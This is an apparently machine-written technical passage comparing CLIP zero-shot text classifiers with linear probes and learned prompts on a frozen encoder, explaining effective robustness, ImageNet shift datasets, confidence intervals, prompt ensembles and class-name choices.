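# Zero-shot text classifiers and trained classifiers on a frozen CLIP encoder under distribution shift

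## The frozen encoder and the classifiers placed on it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021. Each model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training brings the vectors of a picture and the sentence paired with it close together. A user can therefore classify a picture using only the class names, by choosing the name whose vector is closest to the picture's. This is called a zero-shot classifier, and it needs no labelled pictures.

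Ordinary classifiers, with weights fitted to labelled images, can also use the same image encoder. If the encoder's own weights stay fixed, it is called a frozen encoder, and every classifier placed on it, called a head, starts from the same features. The heads can still differ in how well they perform under distribution shift, when test images differ systematically from the images used for fitting. For example, a head fitted to photographs of dogs might be tested on pencil sketches of dogs.

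### How training lines up images and text

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) assembled 400 million image-text pairs from public internet sources without sorting the images into classes. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 query terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term, so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones.

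Each training batch contains N = 32,768 image-caption pairs. The image encoder computes a feature vector for each image, a learned matrix projects that vector into a space shared with text, and a final step rescales the result to length 1. Captions go through the text encoder, a separate projection and the same rescaling. The dot product of two such unit vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Comparing every image with every caption gives an N × N table of similarities. The N entries on the diagonal are for true pairs, and the other N² − N, more than a billion, are for mismatched pairs.

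The loss treats each row of the table as a multiple-choice question (which of these 32,768 captions came with this image?) and each column as the reverse question. For each question it takes the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, and it averages over both directions. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict captions word by word. A 63-million-parameter language model trained that way learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occur, and switching the simpler model to the matching task improved its efficiency by another factor of four. They also point out that each training step amounts to classification on an artificial dataset with 32,768 classes, each with one example and described only by text. Zero-shot classification is thus close to the task that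 training optimises.

The image encoder comes in several sizes and designs. The counts below are for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 16-by-16-pixel squares and processes them in 12 layers. Its internal features are vectors of 768 numbers, which a projection reduces to the 512 numbers of the shared space. The matching text encoder takes in each word piece as a 512-number embedding. It then normalises and projects the activations at the end-of-text marker to produce the sentence's vector.

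### One formula and several ways to choose W

Write z for an image's feature vector, with d numbers, and collect one weight vector per class in a matrix W with d rows and K columns. Nearly all the heads at issue here compute

$$s = \frac{z^\top W}{\tau}, \qquad p(y=k \mid z) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

The left-hand formula computes each class's score by taking the dot product of z with that class's column and dividing by a temperature τ. The right-hand formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A smaller τ widens the gaps between scores and makes the probabilities more uneven, but doesn't change which class ranks first. CLIP's training sets τ along with the other weights and keeps it at or above 0.01.

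To build a text classifier, one fills each of the K class names into a prompt template, such as "a photo of a {class}", encodes the resulting sentences with the text encoder, and uses the K unit vectors as the columns of W. Radford and colleagues describe the result as a multinomial logistic regression with unit-length inputs, unit-length weights and no bias term. The text encoder runs only once for a given list of classes, after which W is stored and reused.

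*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced CoOp (Context Optimization), which keeps the class name in the prompt but replaces the embeddings of the words around it with continuous context vectors fitted to labelled images. After fitting, the text encoder again produces one column of W per class. The learned prompt is static, meaning that W stays the same for every image.

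A linear probe does not use the text encoder. It is a logistic regression that learns every entry of W directly from labelled images. The columns of W can have any length, and τ can stay at 1 because the weights absorb the scale. The probe usually also has a bias for each class.

Radford and colleagues fitted the probes for their vision transformers to the features before projection, which for ViT-B/16 means 768 numbers instead of 512. The text classifier is still equivalent to a linear classifier on these features, because the projection is linear and one can multiply it into the text columns to get a W with 768 rows. (Rescaling z to unit length changes all K scores by the same factor, so the highest-scoring class stays the same.) But a probe on the unprojected features can also use at least 256 directions that the projection discards, which no classifier built from text can use. A comparison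 between the two therefore doesn't hold the available features quite constant, even though the encoder is the same.

*Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proposed CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization) as a successor to CoOp. A small network computes one extra vector from the image's features, and CoCoOp adds this vector to each context vector before the prompt goes through the text encoder. Every image therefore gets its own matrix W(z), so the scores are no longer linear in z. Classifying a single image among 1,000 classes also requires encoding 1,000 new prompts.

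For ViT-B/16 and 1,000 classes, any static W on the projected features has 512,000 entries. Methods differ in how many parameters they fit to labelled images to obtain W.

| Head | Fitted numbers | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier with written prompts | 0 | The text encoder supplies every column |
| CoOp with 4 context vectors | 2,048 | 4 × 512, shared by all classes |
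| CoCoOp with 4 context vectors | 34,816 | CoOp's 2,048 plus a 512-to-32-to-512 network, biases left out |
| Linear probe on 512 features | 512,000 | 512 × 1,000, plus 1,000 if each class has a bias |

The probe has 250 times as many fitted numbers as CoOp, and its count grows with the number of classes, while the counts for CoOp and CoCoOp do not. The count is only a rough guide to how freely a method can choose W. CoOp's 2,048 numbers act through the text encoder, so each column of W is still the encoding of a prompt that contains the class name. A CoOp variant with separate context vectors for every class would have 2,048,000 fitted numbers at 4 vectors per class, four times the probe's total, but its columns would still be outputs of the text encoder.

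The zero in the first row also needs a caveat. Zhou and colleagues note in the CoCoOp paper that CLIP's developers tuned the written prompt for each dataset intensively, using all the classes in the test data. No optimiser adjusted any weights, but people looked at labelled results and reworded the prompts.

### A worked example in two dimensions

This example uses invented values, with three classes (dog, cat and car) and two-number features. The image encoder maps a picture to z = (0.96, 0.28), and two heads score z.

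| Class | Text column | Dot product | Probability, τ = 0.01 | Probe column | Dot product | Probability, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 0.960 | 0.92 | (2, −3) | 1.08 | 0.45 |
| Cat | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.936 | 0.08 | (1, 1) | 1.24 | 0.53 |
| Car | (0, 1) | 0.280 | 0.00 | (−3, 2) | −2.32 | 0.02 |

For the text classifier, the score for cat before dividing by the temperature is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.936, slightly below the 0.960 for dog. Dividing by the temperature of 0.01 increases the gap from 0.024 to 2.4, which makes dog e^2.4, or about 11, times as probable as cat. At τ = 1, the text classifier's probabilities would have been 0.40, 0.39 and 0.20, with dog still first but only slightly more probable than cat.

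From the same two numbers, the text classifier predicts dog and the probe predicts cat, and which is right depends on the picture. Suppose that most ImageNet photographs with z near (0.96, 0.28) show cats. Then a procedure that fits W to ImageNet labels can raise accuracy on ImageNet by putting the boundary where the probe has it. If most pencil sketches with z near that point show dogs, the text classifier does better on sketches. No choice of W can get both groups right, because they share the same z.

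A learned prompt can move the boundary, but less freely than the probe can. It cannot set the six numbers in W independently, because all three prompts share the same context vectors, so a change that rotates the column for cat will generally rotate the columns for dog and car too.

### The test sets

ImageNet here means the version with 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. Its makers gathered candidate images, largely from the photo site Flickr, using several search queries per class, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out the ones that showed the class. Reference accuracy is accuracy on the validation images, and shifted accuracy is accuracy on any of the five other sets below.

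| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes covered | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,000 | Web photographs |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New photographs, same procedure |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassify |
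| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 113 | Objects in unusual poses and places |

ImageNetV2 is the mildest shift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to repeat the original procedure as exactly as they could, with Flickr pictures from a similar upload period, the original labelling instructions and at least ten workers per picture. They drew ten images per class in three ways. The standard version matches the original validation set in how often workers selected each picture, and the models they tested lost 11.8 percentage points on it on average. On the version with the most frequently selected pictures, the same models gained 2.1 points. All the versions had correct labels, so a detail of the cleaning step changed average accuracy by about 14 points. Part of the 11.8-point drop may also be an artefact. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020),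 in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, cite an estimate that the drop shrinks to 3.6% after a correction for statistical bias in the matching.

Wang, Ge and colleagues introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted the results to black and white, downloaded 100 images per class and deleted the wrong ones by hand. If fewer than 50 remained in a class, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50. They give the dataset's size as a round 50,000 images, while Zhou and colleagues list 50,889 in the CoOp paper.

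ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions) consists of the kinds of images excluded from ImageNet, whose annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings". Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly Flickr for terms such as "lighthouse cartoon", had crowd workers filter the results and then had graduate students check them. They also added line drawings from an earlier dataset after removing mirrored duplicates. This was very probably ImageNet-Sketch, which contains mirrored duplicates in classes that had few images. Good scores on both datasets should therefore not count as two independent successes.

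ImageNet-A consists of pictures selected because networks trained on ImageNet misclassified them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded pictures from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran them through two ResNet-50s, standard networks trained on ImageNet. They discarded a picture if the networks classified any of ten crops correctly, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed this filter, and 80 remained after further thinning and selection by hand. *Natural Adversarial Examples* puts human accuracy on the finished set at about 90%, whereas DenseNet-121, a network not used in the filtering, scored about 2%. Low scores for networks trained on ImageNet are therefore partly a result of how the pictures were selected. A probe fitted to ImageNet labels may share some of those networks' mistakes, and a text classifier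 is less likely to.

Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet in 2019. It contains 313 kinds of object, 113 of which match ImageNet classes. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset as pictures of real objects, supplied by crowd workers, with randomised backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. For example, a chair may lie on its side on a bed.

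On datasets that cover only some of the classes, a head can use just the matching columns of W, which makes the task easier. A ResNet-50 misclassifies about 23% of validation images with all 1,000 classes as options, but only 7.9% with just the 200 classes of ImageNet-R. Its 63.9% error on ImageNet-R should therefore be compared with the 7.9%.

All five sets are shifted relative to ImageNet, but not necessarily relative to CLIP's training data. Radford and colleagues attribute CLIP's high accuracy on ImageNet-R to the creative work that they think its 400 million training pairs probably include in large amounts. When a probe fitted to ImageNet photographs fails on a painting, the encoder may well have been trained on thousands of paintings, and its features may contain the information a better W would need to classify the painting correctly.

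CLIP differs from a conventional ImageNet network in its training data, its loss and often its architecture, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the head. Freezing the encoder does isolate it, because every head receives the same feature vectors, which need to be computed only once per test image. Radford and colleagues' first evidence suggests that the choice of W affects robustness enough to be worth measuring. A probe on their best model had reference accuracy 9.2 points higher than the text classifier, while its average shifted accuracy was slightly lower. Raw shifted accuracies are hard to compare across heads, though, because classifiers with higher reference accuracy usually score higher on shifted sets too. The standard remedy is effective robustness, which is the shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy expected from reference accuracy alone.

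## Measuring how much robustness a classifier keeps

The expected value in that subtraction comes from a large collection of ordinary networks. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using both natural shifts, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, and artificially altered images. On most of the natural shifts, the models trained only on ImageNet fell close to a single rising curve when accuracy on the shifted images was plotted against accuracy on the reference images. A better architecture usually raised both accuracies, with shifted accuracy rising by about as much as the curve predicts.

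Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem this creates with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted set but drops 14 points from its standard score, while the first drops 5. Taori and colleagues therefore measure robustness by how far a model lies above the curve.

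### Evaluate, restrict, fit, subtract

The first step is to run the head on the ImageNet validation images and on each shifted set. The second is to restrict both accuracies to the classes that the shifted set shares with ImageNet, such as the 200 in ImageNet-R.

Two datasets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, have broad categories that each span several ImageNet classes, so Taori and colleagues give each category the highest score among its classes. In YTBB-Robust, for example, the score for "person" is the highest of the scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. Radford and colleagues instead built a text classifier from each dataset's own class names, which raised average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few datasets. A comparison of two heads should therefore use the same class mapping for both, because a better mapping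 can make a head look more robust.

The third step is to fit the baseline trend, written β. Taori and colleagues fit it only to "standard" models, 78 in their collection, which used no training data beyond the 1,000-class ImageNet set and no technique aimed at robustness. They first convert each accuracy x to its logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), and then fit a straight line with slope a and intercept b:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = a\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b$$

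The logit scale stretches the two ends of the accuracy range. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% and raising it from 90% to 93.1% both multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, so the two steps have the same length on this scale.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, compared scales for plotting ImageNet accuracy against ImageNetV2 accuracy. A straight line explained 98.4% of the variance in raw accuracies, 99.6% in logit-transformed accuracies, and 99.5% on the probit scale, which uses the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted one line to the average accuracy on all five shifted sets, with a correlation of 0.99.

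| Shifted accuracy | Slope a | Intercept b | β(75%) | β(80%) | Fit from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.9225 | −0.4896 | 62.8% | 68.8% | Andreassen and colleagues |
| Average of five sets | 0.76 | −1.49 | 34.2% | 39.3% | Crabbé and colleagues |

The last step is the subtraction. For a head h with reference accuracy r(h) and shifted accuracy s(h), effective robustness is

$$\rho(h) = s(h) - \beta(r(h))$$

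in percentage points. A head on the curve has ρ = 0.

If an intervention turns head h into head h′, its relative robustness is the change in shifted accuracy, τ = s(h′) − s(h). Effective and relative robustness can have opposite signs. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberately harmful pixel changes for consistency across neighbouring video frames. The networks' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so on average the ordinary networks classified more frames correctly. Taori and colleagues therefore want a useful intervention to be positive on both measures.

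The best argument for using a curve fitted to past networks as the standard is that many ordinary changes move a model along it. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) varied model size, regularisation, training time and the amount of training data on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset of small images, and the models stayed on one line. When Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change.

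This correlation is an empirical regularity, so one has to check it for each shift. In a tumour-detection task with slides from an unseen hospital, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative. If β were fitted to such data, the resulting values of ρ would mean very little.

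### Two heads on one encoder

Suppose head 1 is a text classifier and head 2 a trained head on the same frozen encoder. Subtracting one effective robustness from the other gives

$$\rho_2 - \rho_1 = (s_2 - s_1) - \big[\beta(r_2) - \beta(r_1)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the relative robustness of switching heads. The bracketed term is how much the baseline rises between the two reference accuracies. So a trained head keeps its effective robustness only if its shifted accuracy rises as much as an ordinary ImageNet network's would for the same gain in reference accuracy.

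The accuracies in this example are hypothetical, but the ImageNetV2 fit is the published one. The text classifier scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2, and the trained head scores 80% and 72%.

| Head | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy | β | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 75% | 69% | 62.8% | 6.2 |
| Trained head | 80% | 72% | 68.8% | 3.2 |
| Change | +5.0 | +3.0 | +6.0 | −3.0 |

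The trained head is more accurate on both test sets, although it has lost about half of its effective robustness. It is therefore still the better choice for classifying images like those in ImageNetV2. The loss in ρ means only that its extra accuracy on ImageNet carried over to ImageNetV2 less well than usual.

Even a gain of 5 points on both sets would have lowered effective robustness by a point, because the baseline rises by 6. The baseline can rise by more than 5 points even though the line's slope is below 1, because the slope applies to logits. Shifted accuracies are closer to 50% than reference accuracies, and the same change in logits changes accuracy by more percentage points there.

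Crabbé and colleagues report a real case of the same pattern, though they fine-tuned the whole network, including the encoder. Fine-tuning raised one CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 36% to 69% and its average accuracy over the five shifted sets from 27% to 36%. By their fit, its effective robustness fell from about 14 points to about 7.

The rule uses only the difference between two values of β, so an error that shifts the whole baseline by a constant cancels out. If the heads have equal reference accuracy, that difference is zero and no baseline is needed. In one such comparison by Radford and colleagues, a logistic regression fitted to 16 labelled images per class matched their text classifier on ImageNet but had lower accuracy under shift.

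### A gain that comes from answering at random

Effective robustness can also rise when a classifier gets worse. Suppose a program ignores its classifier with probability p and picks one of the K classes at random. Its expected accuracies are

$$r_p = (1-p)\,r + \frac{p}{K}, \qquad s_p = (1-p)\,s + \frac{p}{K}$$

As p goes from 0 to 1, the point (r_p, s_p) moves in a straight line from the original classifier to chance, which for 1,000 classes is 0.1% on both axes. In raw accuracies, the baseline curves below the diagonal, so the straight path can move away from it at first.

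When a fifth of its answers are made random, the text classifier in the worked example drops to 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet and 55.2% on ImageNetV2. For a classifier with 60.0% on ImageNet, the baseline on ImageNetV2 is only 47.1%, so effective robustness rises from 6.2 to 8.1 points even though the classifier got worse on both datasets. When four fifths of the answers are random, effective robustness falls to 2.8 points.

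Drawing this path on the plot allows any lower-accuracy variant to be compared with it. If a new prompt lowers the classifier's ImageNet accuracy to 60%, its accuracy on ImageNetV2 must be above 55.2% for its higher ρ to indicate a real gain in robustness. Fang and colleagues made this comparison for more than a hundred variations of CLIP's prompts and found that random answering could account for the gains.

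Crabbé and colleagues also report the ratio of shifted to reference accuracy, which random answering barely changes. In the example, it is 0.92 both before and after the random answers. But the ratio rises with reference accuracy even for ordinary networks. On the ImageNetV2 baseline, it goes from 0.79 at a reference accuracy of 60% to 0.86 at 80%, so it does not separate robustness from reference accuracy.

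### The objection to a single reference set

All of this uses ImageNet as the reference, which is natural for networks trained on ImageNet, but CLIP learned from other images. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that an ImageNet reference makes models trained on other data look more robust than they are. A model tends to score lower on a reference set that doesn't match its training data, so the baseline predicts a low accuracy under shift, which the model easily exceeds.

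A test of the argument used two different reference sets to compare models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images from Flickr. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models mostly had higher accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a given reference accuracy, so they appeared more robust. With a test set drawn from YFCC as the reference, the ImageNet models mostly had higher accuracy on ImageNetV2 and appeared more robust.

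Their proposal is to control for both accuracies at once. If x is accuracy on ImageNet and y is accuracy on a test set drawn from the other training source, the baseline becomes a plane:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y) = w_x\operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y\operatorname{logit}(y) + b$$

They built a second test set from LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web. They searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept images that matched exactly one class, and held out 50 images for each of 408 classes. They then fitted the plane by least squares to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on a 15-million-pair sample of LAION, or on mixtures of the two. The table compares the plane with a single-reference baseline, with effective robustness averaged over the 14 models trained only on LAION.

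| Shifted set | R², ImageNet only | R², both references | ρ of LAION models, ImageNet only | ρ of LAION models, both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 |

Adding the second reference set lowers the LAION models' effective robustness, averaged over the four sets, from 5.96 points to zero. The single-reference figures understate the usual gap because Shi and colleagues fitted that baseline to all 107 models, and the pure ImageNet models average −5.05 on it. The two groups were therefore 11 points apart, and the second reference set removes practically all of that difference.

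Adding a predictor to a regression always improves its fit to the data used for fitting, so it is better to test the regression on models left out of the fit. In one such test, on downloaded CLIP models trained on the 400-million-pair version of LAION, adding the predictor reduced average effective robustness from 22.6 points to 1.3. On ImageNet-R, effective robustness fell from 39.8 points to 7.5.

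By this measure, zero-shot CLIP has little advantage beyond what its accuracy on images like those it was trained on predicts, although its accuracy on sketches and paintings is still as high as before. The result also agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP's robustness comes from its training images and hardly at all from language supervision.

The stronger conclusion that CLIP has no robustness advantage warrants caution. LAION comes from the open web, so a test set drawn from it may well include drawings and paintings. Accuracy on that set would then partly measure the ability that ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are meant to test, and controlling for that accuracy would remove a real difference in that ability. The table is consistent with this, since the second reference set improves the fit most on those two sets. Shi and colleagues assume that their two reference sets resemble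 each other more than either resembles the shifted sets, and they acknowledge that the shifted sets may be less of a shift for models trained on web data.

Crabbé and colleagues discuss the objection but keep ImageNet as the sole reference because they are interested in the shift from ImageNet to its variants. Zero-shot CLIP models do stand out under that shift.

### Whether the objection reaches heads on one encoder

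Two heads on the same frozen encoder share all of the encoder's training data, which removes the main difference that worried Shi and colleagues. Some difference remains because a linear probe has been fitted to ImageNet labels and a text classifier has not, so ImageNet is in-distribution only for the probe.

With a second reference set, the bracket in the two-head rule would contain β(r₂, y₂) − β(r₁, y₁). If fitting to ImageNet raises accuracy on ImageNet and lowers it on images like CLIP's training data, the two changes would shift the prediction in opposite directions, so the measured loss of effective robustness would be smaller and might disappear.

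Shi and colleagues' results for fine-tuned models suggest that this can happen. With ImageNet as the only reference, their LAION models average 5.96 points before fine-tuning on ImageNet and −1.29 after it, an apparent loss of about 7 points. With both references, the averages are 0.00 and 2.01, so the loss disappears. Adding the second reference reduces the YFCC models' loss from 3.6 points to 1.0. These results are weak evidence about heads, because fine-tuning changed the encoders and the groups before and after may not contain the same models. Nobody can run the full test on OpenAI's CLIP models, because the company has not released their training data.

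The safest evidence about heads therefore doesn't depend on β. A drop in raw shifted accuracy is the same whatever the reference set, and so is the difference in shifted accuracy between two heads that tie on ImageNet. A fall in ρ while shifted accuracy stays level is weaker evidence. It means that the gain on ImageNet failed to transfer, not that the head has become worse at anything.

### Error bars and averages

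Every accuracy is estimated from a finite number of images, so it has sampling error. Taori and colleagues use 99.5% Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals, an exact method for proportions, and Miller and colleagues use 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals. At 70% accuracy, a 95% interval is roughly ±0.9 points on ImageNetV2, which has 10,000 images, and ±2.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which has 1,109.

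Two heads tested on the same images need a paired comparison, because they are both right or both wrong on many of them. For the earlier heads with 69% and 72% on ImageNetV2, if only the trained head is right on 750 images and only the text classifier is right on 450, the 3-point difference has an interval of about ±0.7 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would widen the interval to ±1.3 points, which could hide a real difference between similar heads.

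The baseline is also uncertain. Taori and colleagues randomly resample their standard models 1,000 times, refit the line each time and report the range that contains 95% of the results. This does not test the choice of curve. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) fitted two line segments to the raw accuracies of 66 ImageNet models, and the fit was almost identical in quality to the probit fit. Ordinary networks also scatter around the line. On ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues report an effective robustness of −0.77 points for a ResNet-50 and +1.01 for GoogLeNet, an older network, so a value of half a point is not unusual on that dataset.

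ImageNet-A needs separate treatment because its makers filtered it with ResNet-50s. Networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 score near chance on it. Taori and colleagues fit two lines that meet at the ResNet-50's accuracy, and found that above that accuracy each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. On the steeper line, a one-point difference in reference accuracy moves β by 8 points or more, which can exceed any difference between heads. Fang and colleagues exclude the set from some of their averages for this reason, and Shi and colleagues exclude it altogether.

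Most papers average over several shifted sets, and the choice of sets affects the result. The usual average weights five sets equally, whatever their size, and two of them, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, largely test the same thing. Radford and colleagues average over seven by adding the two video sets. Replacing their text classifier with a linear probe made no significant difference on the video sets, and including two changes near zero reduces the average change to about 5/7 of its five-set value. A loss of 2.1 points over five sets would become 1.5 points over seven, even though the classifiers are the same.

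An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. The same probe declined slightly on average, but it improved on ImageNetV2 and got worse on the other four image sets. Results for each set are therefore more informative. Each set needs its own baseline, because β is curved and the effective robustness of an average generally differs from the average of the effective robustnesses.

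## Building the classifier from written prompts

The same frozen encoder can produce many different text classifiers, depending on the name chosen for each class and the sentences the names are put into. These choices change ImageNet accuracy by several points. A trained head that beats a carelessly worded text classifier may still lose to a well-worded one, so any comparison between the two methods depends on how the text classifier was worded.

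### From class names to the columns of W

The standard procedure builds one column per class:

1. Choose a name for the class, such as "tench".
2. Put the name into every template in a set T, giving sentences such as "a photo of a tench" and "a drawing of a tench".
3. Run each sentence through the text encoder g and rescale its vector to length 1.
4. Average the vectors.
5. Rescale the average to length 1.

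*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) writes the last two steps as

$$m_c = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} g(t_c), \qquad w_c = \frac{m_c}{\lVert m_c \rVert}$$

where t_c is template t with the name of class c inserted. With 80 templates and 1,000 classes, the text encoder has to process 80,000 sentences, but only once. The finished W is the same size as one built from a single template, so classifying an image costs no more than before.

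Some implementations instead average the scores of the separate templates, which is equivalent to using m_c without step 5 and can change the predicted class. The squared length of m_c equals the average cosine similarity among the class's sentence vectors, so a class whose sentence vectors are widely scattered gets a shorter m_c and lower scores. For example, if one class has an m_c of length 0.90 and a score of 0.270 for some image, while another has length 0.86 and a score of 0.262, the first class is predicted. After step 5, the scores are 0.300 and 0.305, and the second class is predicted.

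A simple model, which ignores the rescaling, suggests why averaging helps. Split each sentence vector into three parts:

$$g(t_c) = a_c + b_t + e_{t,c}$$

Here a_c depends only on the class, b_t depends only on the template, and e_{t,c} is specific to that class name in that template. Because b_t adds the same amount to every class's score, it can't change which class ranks first, but e_{t,c} can. For example, "A origami crane" points strongly towards a folded paper bird, which is unhelpful if the class is the construction machine. Averaging over many templates shrinks e_{t,c}, by a factor of about the square root of the number of templates if these terms are independent.

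### What averaging adds on ImageNet and on the shifted sets

With the ViT-B/16 encoder, Zhou and colleagues measured 66.73% accuracy on ImageNet for the single template "a photo of a {class}" and 68.74% for an ensemble of templates that CLIP's developers had selected. The ensemble improved accuracy by 2.2 points with ResNet-50 and 1.7 points with ViT-B/32.

OpenCLIP's *zero shot metadata*, a documentation page for an open-source implementation of CLIP, lists seven selected templates from OpenAI's prompt-engineering notebook. OpenAI's full ImageNet list has 80. Of the seven, one mentions a bad photo, one a large object and one a small object. The others are "a origami {class}", "a {class} in a video game", "art of the {class}" and "itap of a {class}", where "itap" is internet shorthand for "I took a picture".

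Zhou and colleagues report results for the selected templates only on ImageNet. *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports the same encoder's accuracy with the full list of templates on ImageNet and four shifted datasets.

| Text classifier, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 66.73 | 60.86 | 46.09 | 47.87 | 73.98 |
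| 80 templates, averaged | 68.34 | 61.88 | 48.24 | 49.89 | 77.65 |
| Gain | 1.61 | 1.02 | 2.15 | 2.02 | 3.67 |

Trained heads on this encoder should have to beat the baseline in the second row. It needs no labelled images beyond those people looked at while writing the prompts, and it averages 59.4% over the four shifted sets, against 57.2% for the single template. Many papers compare their method only with the single template, but a learned prompt can easily beat that template's 73.98% on ImageNet-R and still fall short of the second row's 77.65%.

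The gain on ImageNetV2 is smaller than the baseline trend predicts. By the fit given earlier, an ordinary network that improved from 66.73% to 68.34% on ImageNet would gain 1.7 points on ImageNetV2, so the ensemble's effective robustness there falls from 7.1 points to 6.4. The gain on ImageNet-R is more than twice the gain on ImageNet. One plausible reason is that ImageNet-R consists of the kinds of images that many of the templates describe. *What does a platypus look like?* (2023) prints all 80 templates, and 34 of them name something other than an ordinary photograph of the object, including sculptures, graffiti, tattoos, embroidery, cartoons and plush toys.

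*A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (Allingham, Ren et al., 2023) compares the bare class name with the prompt "A photo of {class}." on ViT-B/16. Adding the words raised accuracy on ImageNet from 63.94% to 66.37%, but lowered it on ImageNet-R from 74.92% to 73.78%. The drop seems to come from calling every image a photo when ImageNet-R contains mostly paintings and toys.

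Their 80-template ensemble scored 68.31% on ImageNet, nearly the same as in the table, but 49.13% on ImageNet-A, compared with 49.89% in the table. They attribute discrepancies between their CLIP results and OpenAI's partly to a different image-resizing routine. A half-point difference between heads from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one head is better.

### Class names

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that groups synonyms. Many WordNet names make poor prompts, so OpenAI's researchers rewrote them. *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) compared the two lists using the template "a photo of a {class}" and reported 64.44% accuracy with the default names and 66.58% with the rewritten ones. This gain is about as large as the gain from averaging templates.

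Ambiguous class names explain part of this. CLIP's text encoder treated "nail" as a fingernail, so OpenAI changed the name to "metal nail". *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that ImageNet's "sorrel" is a horse of a certain colour, while most people use the word for a plant. The new name is "common sorrel horse".

Because the classifier assigns each image to the class whose prompt matches it best, renaming one class can also affect accuracy on others. When *Flaws of ImageNet* renamed "coffee maker" to "coffeepot", accuracy rose for that class and also for "espresso machine", whose name was unchanged. Changing a name may also reduce accuracy on another class. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) reports that CLIP assigns images of screws to "metal nail", and suggests that the adjective added to fix the nail class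 biases the comparison with the plain noun "screw".

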